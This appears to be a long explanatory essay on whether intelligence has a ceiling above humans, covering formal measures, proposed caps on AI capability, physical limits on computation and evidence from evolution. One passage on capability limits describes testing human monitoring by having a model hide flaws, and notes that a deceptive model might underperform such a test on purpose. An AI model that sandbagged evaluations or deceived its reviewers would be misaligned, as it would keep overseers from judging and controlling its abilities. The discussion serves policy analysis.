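Draughts has since reached the same point. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues worked out a way to play it that never loses, and no future player can improve on that. Marion Tinsley, probably the strongest human player ever, had come very close to this limit without a computer, losing fewer than ten games in a career of about 45 years.

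Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a machine that could follow every line of chess to its end, but probably not enough to do the same for Go, which has about 10^170 legal positions. Even harder games are easy to invent, and in such a game players can keep improving for as long as the universe lasts without reaching perfect play.

The real world is much richer than chess, and Hutter concedes that the right scale for it may have no upper limit. He adds that even if Υ is the right scale, a tiny numerical lead could decide who survives or holds power, much as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

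The weights make tiny differences in score likely. One famously small chess program takes up 487 bytes, or 3,896 bits. An environment that needed a program of that length would have a weight of about 1 divided by 10^1,173, so a novice who became a perfect player could add no more than that to their score from that environment. A perfect player would presumably do better in many similar environments too. Still, the scores of a person and a superintelligence might differ only in a distant decimal place, and the scores alone wouldn't show what that difference meant in practice.

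Hutter notes that researchers have often called human behaviour irrational and later found that it made sense given people's actual goals, which is one reason to think people might already be near the limit of intelligence. He still sees no good argument that they are. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, in ways that go beyond speed, and he extrapolates that much more intelligent machines are plausible. But the progression from worms to dogs to people would look the same whether or not the limit were just above human intelligence.

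### Which computer measures the complexity?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A computer with a built-in instruction for chess could simulate a game using a program only a few digits long, while an ordinary computer would need thousands of digits. So calculating K(μ) requires first choosing a particular universal computer, called the *reference machine*. Legg and Hutter's formula works with any universal computer.

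Suppose there are only two environments, and on one reference machine their shortest programs are one and three digits long. The weights are then 0.5 and 0.125. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, so it scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.4625. Agent B earns 0.4 and 1.0, so it scores 0.325. On another machine the lengths might be reversed, and B would lead by 0.55 to 0.1625. A scores higher whenever the first environment's program is shorter, even by one digit, and B scores higher otherwise.

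For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program. If the translator has 100 digits, no program has to be more than 100 digits longer on one machine than on the other. An extra 100 digits is negligible for a file of a billion digits, but it can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, and the environments with the most weight have the shortest programs.

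Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, however stupid, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. AIXI also needs a reference machine to weigh its programs, and a bad one can make it perform very poorly. Suppose the machine has a very short program for a world in which an agent that stops pressing the left button never receives any reward again. As long as the left button keeps giving a little reward, AIXI will give this world so much weight that it never tries the other button, so it never finds out whether doing so would really end its rewards.

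If the list of tasks is short, dominance can rank minds without anyone deciding how much each task counts. One mind dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that this method fails when the tasks include every computable environment, because for every agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and nothing else. Even a brick would get the top score in an environment that rewards only staying still, so no other agent could dominate it.

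Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, argues that we can close the loophole by taking the laws of physics as the reference machine. An environment would then be simple if our universe could produce it with few physical resources, however long the program for it would be in a particular programming language. This makes sense for minds that have to live in our universe. But Özkural offers several physical measures of complexity, based on the space, energy or action that a computation needs, and which of two environments counts as simpler could depend on the measure used.

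He also estimates that a learner starting with no knowledge couldn't reliably discover a pattern longer than about 400 digits, even with all the computation the universe has performed so far. If that is roughly right, a head start of 100 digits is enormous.

A reference machine would probably have to be rigged to rank a worm above a person. But even without rigging, the choice of machine can greatly change the size of the gap between a person and a superintelligence, and the gradient view is mainly a claim about the size of that gap.

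### Learning from little

In 2019 François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a designer can produce it by supplying enough built-in knowledge or enough practice, as Deep Blue's designers did. A fair comparison has to account for what each system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the new task differs from anything it had seen before. His ARC-AGI puzzles therefore rely on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple shapes.

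People do very well by this standard. A child has heard roughly 100 million words by the age of twelve, while developers have trained language models on more than ten trillion, about 100,000 times as many. Part of the human advantage may come from knowledge that evolution built into the brain. Chollet would subtract such knowledge, but nobody knows how much there is.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes Chollet's measure as capability per unit of input, and notes that the input could be data, built-in information or computing power. The choice of input can change which learner scores higher. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days of training, while a professional who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. The professional learns far more efficiently per game, though AlphaGo Zero ended up the stronger player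 and learned more than 3,000 times faster.

Efficiency has a natural limit on some problems. No mind, however intelligent, can reliably identify one animal from a list of 1,024 with fewer than ten yes-or-no questions, and a sensible person with the list needs no more than ten. But scientists have to think of the possible explanations themselves, and a mind that thought of better ones might need far fewer experiments. By Chollet's measure, then, people are at the limit on some problems and an unknown distance below it on others.

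Chollet thinks that general intelligence only makes sense relative to some range of tasks, and he deliberately takes the human range as the standard.

### Infinite on one scale, 100 percent on another

Ord shows that it is hard to turn a ranking into distances even with chess ratings. A rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. Gaining 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. If chess programs gained 400 points every decade, their progress could correctly be called steady, as measured by rating, or exponential, as measured by strength.

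Neither ratings nor odds have an upper limit, because when a number grows without limit, its logarithm does too. Ord's example is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know how far people are from the maximum, because only one of its two measures has a maximum. Engineers often measure a system by the average time it runs before it makes a mistake, which has no upper limit. They could also measure how often it gets the right answer, which can't exceed 100%. The two measures differ in the same way as Hutter's two scales for chess skill.

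Suppose a person makes a mistake in one task out of 100, and a machine in one out of 10,000. If we measure them by the share of right answers, the person scores 99 percent and the machine 99.99 percent, so the person is already 99 percent of the way to the top. If we measure them by the average number of tasks between mistakes, the machine is 100 times better, and both are infinitely far from the top, because a machine that never made mistakes would have an infinite score.

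Ord compares this to a puzzle in physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which a quantity became infinite at the edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came only from the coordinates he had used.

Something similar could happen with one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. The research organization METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Ord thinks this "time horizon" behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. But it might still be less creative than a person or need far more examples to learn something new, and another AI might still be much more capable.

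"Far above human" therefore means little until someone chooses a measure, and the best choice depends on what is at stake. In a pub quiz, 99 and 99.99 percent accuracy are practically the same. But an air traffic controller who makes 10,000 decisions a month would make 100 mistakes at 99 percent accuracy and one at 99.99 percent.

### A limit without a number

This became a practical problem in October 2026. At The Curve, a Berkeley conference for AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders, several speakers said that we might want to limit how intelligent future systems can become (Newton, 2026, *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*). They gave few details, and Newton remarked that a lot depends on how we define and assess intelligence.

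On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made a similar proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants all leading companies to follow the same limits so that cautious ones don't fall behind.

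The proposal doesn't set the first limit or name anyone to enforce it. Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, in a short comment that borrows OpenAI's title, *People must remain in control of the future*.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually came next. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

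Pachocki's reasoning is close to Legg and Hutter's. A good predictor can also compress a text, because it only has to store what it failed to predict. Pachocki thinks most techniques in modern AI make use of intelligence that comes from training a better compressor. Since 2006, Hutter has funded a prize for compressing Wikipedia for much the same reason.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the idea but finds two obvious problems. Perplexity reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By OpenAI's figures, it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, although other kinds of training had made the newer model far more capable. A cap on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress.

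Scores also depend on the test material and on how a developer splits text into pieces. If one model's pieces are twice as long as another's, its perplexity will be 100 where the other's is 10, even if both predict the text equally well. Developers could correct for piece length by measuring surprise per character, but they would still need to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

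A harder problem is that OpenAI wants a limit relative to people, and people are bad at predicting text. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people did worse at it than even GPT-3 Ada, a small language model that could do little else well. On this measure, machines had passed people before ChatGPT existed. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, may be useful for comparing one model with another, but it can't show how far either is above a person in intelligence.

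Newton also mentions the possibility of restricting computing power. Computing power has a clear unit, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount, so a fixed limit would permit steadily more capable models.

In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) objects to measuring intelligence in amounts. He quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test." A legal cap on intelligence would give companies a reason to take this definition literally, because they could keep their scores just under the limit while improving their models in ways the score missed.

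However, a limit relative to people doesn't have to specify an amount of intelligence. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Testers could check this by asking a model to hide a flaw in a long piece of work and counting how often human reviewers find it. This would compare the model with people directly, without anyone having to decide how to weigh chess against poetry. If perplexity fell sharply, testers could repeat the test before training continued.

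Someone would still have to decide whether the reviewers may use AI assistants. If they may, the limit will rise every time the assistants improve, even if the reviewers understand less and less of what they approve. But a ban on assistants might cause the limit to stop models that people could have monitored with help. A model good enough at deceiving its reviewers might also do badly on the test on purpose.

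## How much room does physics leave above the human brain?

Ord lists six points at which a mind that kept improving itself might stall. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it would still lose a game in which its opponent had too large an advantage. A lower ceiling is the most intelligence that a given amount of matter and energy could support. Our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and spreading to others would be slow.

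A particular kind of hardware or algorithm, such as silicon chips or neural networks, may reach its limits much sooner. Even a perfect silicon chip might compute far less than physics allows. Training data may also run out, because people leave much of what they know unwritten. And the machine that starts the process may have a flaw that stops it from designing a much better successor.

A mind stops improving at the first limit it reaches. Ord thinks that an intelligence explosion might end far below perfect rationality, and that people often picture it ending only there. Physics is most informative about the limits on matter, energy and hardware.

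### What a kilogram of matter could compute

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated how much a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do. In quantum mechanics, the more energy a system has, the faster it can change from one distinguishable state to another. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, by E = mc². If all of that energy went into computing, the machine could do about 5 × 10^50 simple operations per second and store about 10^31 bits.

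To reach this limit, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, so it would resemble a nuclear explosion. Lloyd warned that engineers might never reach it, however ingenious they become. Ordinary computers fall short because nearly all their energy is locked up in their atoms and they use billions of electrons to store a single bit.

A limit found by the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer in 1961 is more useful for comparing brains with machines. Suppose a bit might be either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. Nobody can now tell from the bit which it was before. But the laws of physics never merge two different pasts completely, so the difference must survive somewhere, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. In other words, erasing a bit produces heat. The minimum is

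k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature above absolute zero and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, which would pay for about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. A colder machine would need less energy for each one, but on Earth its refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cold saved.

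### Why erasures are not operations

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and used several methods of estimation. One method starts with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Each synapse receives between one signal every ten seconds and one every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second in total. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He gave less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21.

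The figure of 7 × 10^21 counts erased bits, while 10^15 counts arithmetic operations, so their ratio of seven million doesn't measure how much more efficient the brain could be. An efficient digital circuit erases about 512 bits to multiply two 8-bit numbers, so each operation would use at least 512 times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit.

The table shows how much the answer depends on what we assume.

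| Operations per second | Bits erased per operation | Minimum power | The brain's 20 watts, compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | 0.000003 watts | 7 million times as much |
| 10^15 | 512 | 0.0015 watts | 13,000 times as much |
| 10^17 | 512 | 0.15 watts | 130 times as much |
| 6 × 10^18 | 128 | 2.4 watts | 8 times as much |

The last row uses the assumptions of *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025). That paper also counts only the roughly 3 watts that the brain spends on computing and communication, and concludes that the brain uses 1.26 times the minimum. With Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second, the same calculation would give about 8,000 times the minimum.

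A deeper problem is that a computation doesn't have to erase anything. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take an enormous amount of work, but it loses no information, because multiplying the factors gives the number back. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any computation in steps that can be undone, and so avoid nearly all erasures. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about an idealized physical network. If the network runs slowly enough, using what it has learned takes no energy, and only storing new knowledge requires some minimum amount.

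Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs from the amount of mortar in the old one. The estimate works if the old bridge is brick, but it could be steel. The brain may not do anything like a computer's arithmetic, so we can't work out exactly how much arithmetic would replace it from its energy use. He still thinks replacing it would probably take no more than one operation for each bit the brain has the energy to erase, mainly because its parts use so much energy. A typical signal from a neuron in the cortex uses at least ten billion times Landauer's minimum.

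### Is the brain already efficient?

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that the brain was about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that it was within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

Cannell thinks Landauer's minimum is too low to be useful, because a bit that used so little energy would be wrong about half the time. He estimates that a reliable bit needs around 50 times as much. He adds that brains and chips consist mostly of wiring. If every nanometre of wire needs about as much energy as a reliable bit, the brain's wiring must use at least 0.1 to 1 watt. Its synapses work with varying amounts of electric charge instead of zeros and ones, and need about 100,000 charged particles to match the precision of an 8-bit number, which he estimates takes another 0.1 to 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual use at 10 watts,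 so by his figures there is little room to reduce it.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply posted online, disputes each of these energy requirements. A reliable bit does need more energy to hold it in place, but a machine could recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than a ten-thousandth of the energy that Cannell's synapse needs. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

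A reader of *Brain Efficiency* compared Cannell's wiring estimate with ordinary network cable, which can carry ten billion bits per second in each direction over 100 metres, using 2 to 5 watts at each end. This is 2 to 5 femtojoules (million-billionths of a joule) to send one bit one millimetre. Cannell had estimated 100 femtojoules for reliable signals and about 10 with elaborate error correction. His figure therefore can't be a minimum set by physics, although network cable is far too thick to wire a brain with.

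Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy in each bit, and agreed that he should have said so more clearly. Computers that recover this energy may never be practical. Carlsmith quotes a 2014 interview with MIRI in which Michael Frank, one of the few engineers working on such machines, said that building them would require engineering so precise that today's best devices would look as crude as carved stone tablets.

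Cannell may well be right that engineers using familiar methods will struggle to build a brain-sized computer that runs on much less than 10 watts. But this is a claim about engineering, and a new kind of wire or switch could overturn it.

### A million times the power

Another reader asked Cannell whether his argument would also show that animals are close to optimal, and it probably would. According to *Information thermodynamics* (2024), a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, so each mouse neuron uses about as much energy as one of ours. If efficient parts meant that a mind was near maximum intelligence, mice would be near it too.

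Efficiency also matters less to a machine than to an animal, because a machine can use more power. A million times the brain's 20 watts is 20 megawatts, which a single large data centre can supply. Birds fly very efficiently for the food they eat, as one of Cannell's readers pointed out, but an airliner with plenty of fuel is a better way to cross the Atlantic.

Cannell estimated that if we knew how the brain works, about 1,000 of the graphics chips of the time could run 1,000 brain-sized minds at roughly human speed. Each mind would use about a kilowatt, 100 times as much as a brain, which would cost less than $900 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. According to a comment on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, the world's entire power supply of about 5 terawatts would run 250 million minds at 20 kilowatts each. Energy would then limit the number of such minds,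 but it would not prevent one of them from being far more capable than a person.

Cannell replies that more chips would bring more minds, not faster ones. One chip can do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized mind but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed, so the mind has to be spread over about 1,000 chips. Together, those chips can do enough arithmetic to run 1,000 copies, but they can't easily use the extra capacity to speed up a single copy. This would favour what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. But the owner of a million chips could also try to build one much larger mind, which Cannell's calculation doesn't rule out.

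### Limits that come with a skull

Brains face several limits that machines don't, including the food supply. The brain uses about a fifth of a resting person's energy, and doubling its neurons would take roughly another 20 watts, or about 400 calories a day. That is trivial for most people now but could have been serious for a hunter in a bad winter.

Birth also limits brain size, because a baby's head only just fits through its mother's pelvis. But the brain more than triples in size after birth, so the pelvis limits the adult brain only indirectly.

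Wiring is a more basic problem. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski found in 2000 that white matter, which is mainly long-distance wiring, increases faster than the grey matter it connects in mammal species with larger brains. A species with ten times as much grey matter as another has about 17 times as much white matter. Signals also have farther to travel in larger brains. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's speed means roughly doubling its width, so it takes up about four times the space.

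Making neurons smaller would save space, but very thin fibres start to fire at random. The science writer Douglas Fox reviewed these problems in a 2011 Scientific American article and suggested that human intelligence might be close to the limit for a brain made of neurons. The neuroscientist Michel Hofman was less pessimistic about size, estimating that a brain of our design could grow to about 3,500 cubic centimetres, more than twice its present volume, before extra wiring cancelled the benefit.

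Even if Fox is right, the limit he found applies to only one kind of hardware. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second, so they take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine that used light could be that wide and still send signals from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

### Ten thousand times faster

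Yudkowsky and Soares, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, argue that digital minds could think 10,000 times faster than people. They put the fastest neurons at about 100 signals per second, while transistors can switch a billion times per second or more. Even if a computer needed 1,000 switches in sequence to do the work of one signal, it could do the work of a million signals per second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. At that speed, a machine would do a year of thinking in about 53 minutes.

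They present this as an illustration of what is physically possible, not a forecast. The result depends on how fast neurons are assumed to fire. Cannell says some can fire about 1,000 times per second, which would cut the advantage to a factor of 1,000. The calculation also leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that took many more than 1,000 switches in a row, but nobody knows how many it would take.

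Memory is a bigger obstacle for existing hardware. By Cannell's estimate, a graphics chip would use about 3,000 joules to fetch all the connection strengths in a brain-sized network from memory once. Doing this 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts. Running a single mind 10,000 times faster would take 3 gigawatts, the output of about three large nuclear reactors. So even if existing transistors are fast enough, existing computers may not be able to run a whole brain at anything like that speed.

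The brain avoids most of this energy use by storing the strength of each connection at the synapse that uses it. If a machine did the same and was as efficient as the brain, running it 10,000 times faster than the brain would take 10,000 times Cannell's figure of 10 watts, or 100 kilowatts. A single rack of today's AI chips can use that much. Cannell worries that that much heat in such a small space would melt the machine, but one of his readers calculated that fast-flowing water in a pipe with a cross-section of 0.01 square metres could carry away 400 megawatts.

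The speed of light would also limit the size of a very fast mind, unless its distant parts communicated less often than ours do. If a mind ran 10,000 times faster than ours, signals would have to cross it in 0.15 microseconds, and light travels only 45 metres in that time. A mind a million times faster than ours would have to fit within 45 centimetres.

Physics seems to allow a speed-up of 10,000 times, then, but probably not on the kind of computer that people build now.

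### What more computation buys

Yampolskiy distinguishes between better hardware, which mostly makes a system faster, and new algorithms, which the system needs to get better at improving itself. Neither helps in a completely solved game. Elsewhere, extra computing power usually helps, but each increase helps less than the last. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that training a language model with ten times as much computing power reduced its prediction error by about 11 percent. At that rate, a million times as much would cut the error in half. Nobody knows how much more intelligent that would make a model, and better algorithms could change the rate.

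Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. He thinks progress may level off in areas where computers can't check the answers.

Animals also show that having more neurons isn't enough to make a species more intelligent. Cannell estimates that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in human reasoning, compared with about 20 billion in ours. There is little sign that these whales are nearly twice as intelligent as people, though they may be more intelligent than we realize.

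The clearest example is the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, and any phone has far more computing power than the worm. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real animal in a wide range of situations. The largest supercomputer he discussed could already do 4 × 10^17 operations per second, which is above his whole range of plausible estimates for the human brain, but nobody knew how to make it think like a person.

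Machine learning offers a way around this ignorance, because training can search for and find a program that no one knows how to write. This search takes a great deal of computing. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions needed about a billion times as much computing to train as to label a single picture. If physics allows more computing, it therefore also allows a longer search. But the search needs a way to tell better minds from worse ones, and it is easier to test for skill at chess than for wisdom.

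## What do evolution and human differences say about the room above us?

Evolution is also a search for better minds, with survival and reproduction as the test. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, and since then the human line has learned to talk, do mathematics and build spacecraft. Knowing what changed in the brain, and why it didn't change more, would give us a better idea of whether further change was possible.

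### A larger primate brain

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has about three times as many neurons. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives roughly 86 billion for humans, 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. Many such counts come from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who dissolves brain tissue into an even soup and counts the cell nuclei in a sample. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has an exceptional number of neurons, but its mass is what would be expected of any primate brain with that many. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* adds that the human cortex has about twice as many neurons as the cortex of other great apes, with the same layers and the same mixture of cell types.

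Evolution seems to have got from apes to humans mostly by adding more of what apes already had. This fits the gradient view, since the human brain's 86 billion neurons don't look like an end point. But neuron counts are an unreliable guide to intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant. All but about 6 billion were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Humans have about 16 billion neurons in the cortex alone, which might explain why we are more intelligent than elephants. It wouldn't explain why we seem to be more intelligent than pilot whales, which have more cortical neurons than we do.

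### Apes and two-year-olds

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food or choosing a suitable tool, and others were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68 percent and the orangutans 59 percent. On the social tests, the children averaged 74 percent and both kinds of ape averaged about 35 percent.

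Herrmann and colleagues argued that these results did not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. But the tests may have been too coarse to detect such a difference. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes despite having much smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds whose brains weigh about 15 grams. Macphail might say that these animals differ little in intelligence. If they do differ, the tests hardly detect it, so similar scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weak evidence that the two are equally intelligent.

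The social gap is also less clear-cut than the scores suggest. The experimenters were human, which may have helped the children. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reviews other experiments in which chimpanzees looked toward the place where someone wrongly believed an object was hidden, even though the chimpanzees knew it was gone. Children are also good at more than copying. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* notes that they are more willing than chimpanzees to abandon a learned method when a better one is available.

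### Better learners or better copiers

One explanation of the difference between humans and other apes is that larger brains made our ancestors better at learning in general. Another is that humans learn only somewhat better than other apes, but have language and copy one another well enough for knowledge to build up over generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends this *cumulative culture* explanation in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*.

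One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian desert in 1861. The Yandruwandha people lived there and ate nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared properly. Burke and Wills made flour from it but probably left out a step, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills had normal human brains, but they didn't know how to prepare nardoo safely and couldn't work it out in time.

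If Henrich is right, comparing a modern physicist with a chimpanzee greatly exaggerates the difference between their brains, because most of what the physicist knows came from other people. The comparison is then little evidence of what a brain three times the size of ours could do. If larger brains instead made us better learners in general, tripling the brain took our ancestors from cracking nuts to doing nuclear physics, and it would be surprising if a further increase in size had no effect.

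Defenders of the threshold view might prefer Henrich's explanation, since a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't, and we do. But knowledge can also accumulate faster or slower. People forget most of what they read and take decades to train a successor, so a species that learned faster and passed on more of what it knew would soon be far ahead of us.

Both explanations can also be true. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared two closely related species in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, were better at solving problems than the more solitary Borneans. We would expect this if evolving to learn from others also makes animals better at learning alone.

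*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes two ways in which brains could have grown so fast. In one, better brains produced more culture, which made still better brains more useful. In the other, clever individuals made life harder for their rivals, whose descendants needed to be cleverer to compete. Either process would stop when the drawbacks of a larger brain outweighed its benefits, which could happen long before brains became as intelligent as possible.

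### Is the difference one of kind after all?

In 2008 the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that Darwin was wrong to see continuity between human and animal minds. They accepted that human brains evolved from ape brains, but thought the human mind works in a way no other animal's mind does. In their view, many animals can notice relations between things they perceive, but only humans can reason about the relations themselves.

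Suppose an animal sees two identical triangles and has to choose between two identical circles and a circle with a square. The two circles are the right match only because they, like the triangles, are identical to each other. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued that animals that seem to pass such tests may be responding to something simpler, such as how varied the picture looks. They thought an inability to compare relations also explained why other animals have no grammar, draw no real analogies and don't reason about causes they can't see. In their view, language and culture could not fully explain the difference between humans and other animals, because both depend on the ability to compare relations.

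The evidence has become less favourable to them. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that hooded crows chose the matching pair without training in matching relations. A defender could still say that the crows do this in a simpler way than we do, and it is hard to design a test to rule this out.

If Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli are right, a fairly modest change to an ape's brain made a whole class of thoughts possible. That would show such jumps can happen, but not whether another is possible beyond our level. Even with this ability, people can reason about only a few relations at once. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked academics and graduate students to interpret graphs in which several factors affected one another. They did worse with four factors than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. They might have managed more by working through the graphs in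 stages on paper. Still, a mind that could take in ten factors at once would have more of an ability we already have, without needing another such jump.

### Why haven't we evolved it already?

Evolution has had a long time to improve the brain, so one might suspect that no easy improvements remain. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn this suspicion into a test. They ask why we haven't already evolved a proposed improvement, and they accept three kinds of answer.

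Scarce food and the dangers of birth no longer limit the brain as they once did, partly because doctors can perform caesareans. A brain that would once have needed too much food or made birth too dangerous might now be worth having.

Evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, while people value other things too. A talent for mathematics might make someone's life better without giving them more children.

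The last is that evolution couldn't have produced the improvement, or hasn't had time to. DNA contains instructions for making proteins, and no arrangement of proteins is likely to make a fast silicon chip. Evolution can also get stuck. For example, people would probably be better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix gets infected more easily than a large one, so evolution can't shrink it away gradually. Even useful genes spread slowly. If a gene improves an animal's chances by 0.1 percent, it takes about 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 copies to half of them. For humans that is 230,000 years, most of the time our species has existed.

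If none of these answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg would suspect a hidden drawback. A pill that let us sleep less might have one, for example, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands what else it does. Higher intelligence does much better on this test, since all three answers might apply. So the fact that we haven't evolved to be more intelligent is poor evidence that we couldn't be, though the test doesn't show that any particular change would work.

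### When more of an ability does harm

Some abilities have a best level, and going beyond it makes things worse. Suppose someone is picking berries from bushes five minutes' walk apart. They find 45 berries in their first minute at a bush and 83 in the first three, but need ten minutes to find nearly all 100. Including the walk, they get 7.5 berries per minute if they leave each bush after one minute, 10.4 if they stay for three, and only 6.7 if they stay for ten. They would do worst of all if they kept concentrating on one bush indefinitely.

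Drugs that help people concentrate show something similar. In 2005 Delia Randall and colleagues found that modafinil, which keeps people awake and alert, improved test performance only among volunteers with lower IQs.

Improving one ability can also damage another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. But Shereshevskii had trouble remembering faces, because every change of expression made a face look different to him. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues improved learning and memory in mice by altering a single gene. Other researchers later found that these mice reacted more strongly to lasting pain.

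All this suggests that it is hard to improve a single ability in a brain that otherwise stays the same, which is a good reason not to expect too much from drugs meant to raise intelligence. But it doesn't show that a brain with more neurons or more energy would have to be worse at anything, and our ancestors' brains tripled in size without any obvious loss of other mental abilities.

### Twenty thousand coin tosses

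Average IQ scores rose by as much as 30 points during the last century in some countries, much too fast for genetic change to explain. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) compares this to the increase in height across Europe as people ate better. Better food and schooling let more people reach the limit set by their genes, so these gains don't show that the limit itself can rise.

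Hsu, a physicist, has a different argument that intelligence can go higher than ours. He thinks genes account for more than half of the differences in IQ among people who grew up in good conditions, and that these genetic differences come from about 10,000 variants, each with a tiny effect. This would mean that nobody has ever inherited close to all the variants that raise IQ.

To see why, suppose there are 10,000 places in the genome where one of two versions of the DNA raises intelligence by the same small amount. Everyone has two copies of each place, so there are 20,000 chances to get the better version. If both versions are equally common, this is like tossing 20,000 coins. The average person gets 10,000 heads, and the standard deviation is the square root of 20,000 × ½ × ½, or about 71. The best possible genome would have 20,000 heads, which is 10,000 more than average, or about 141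 standard deviations above the mean.

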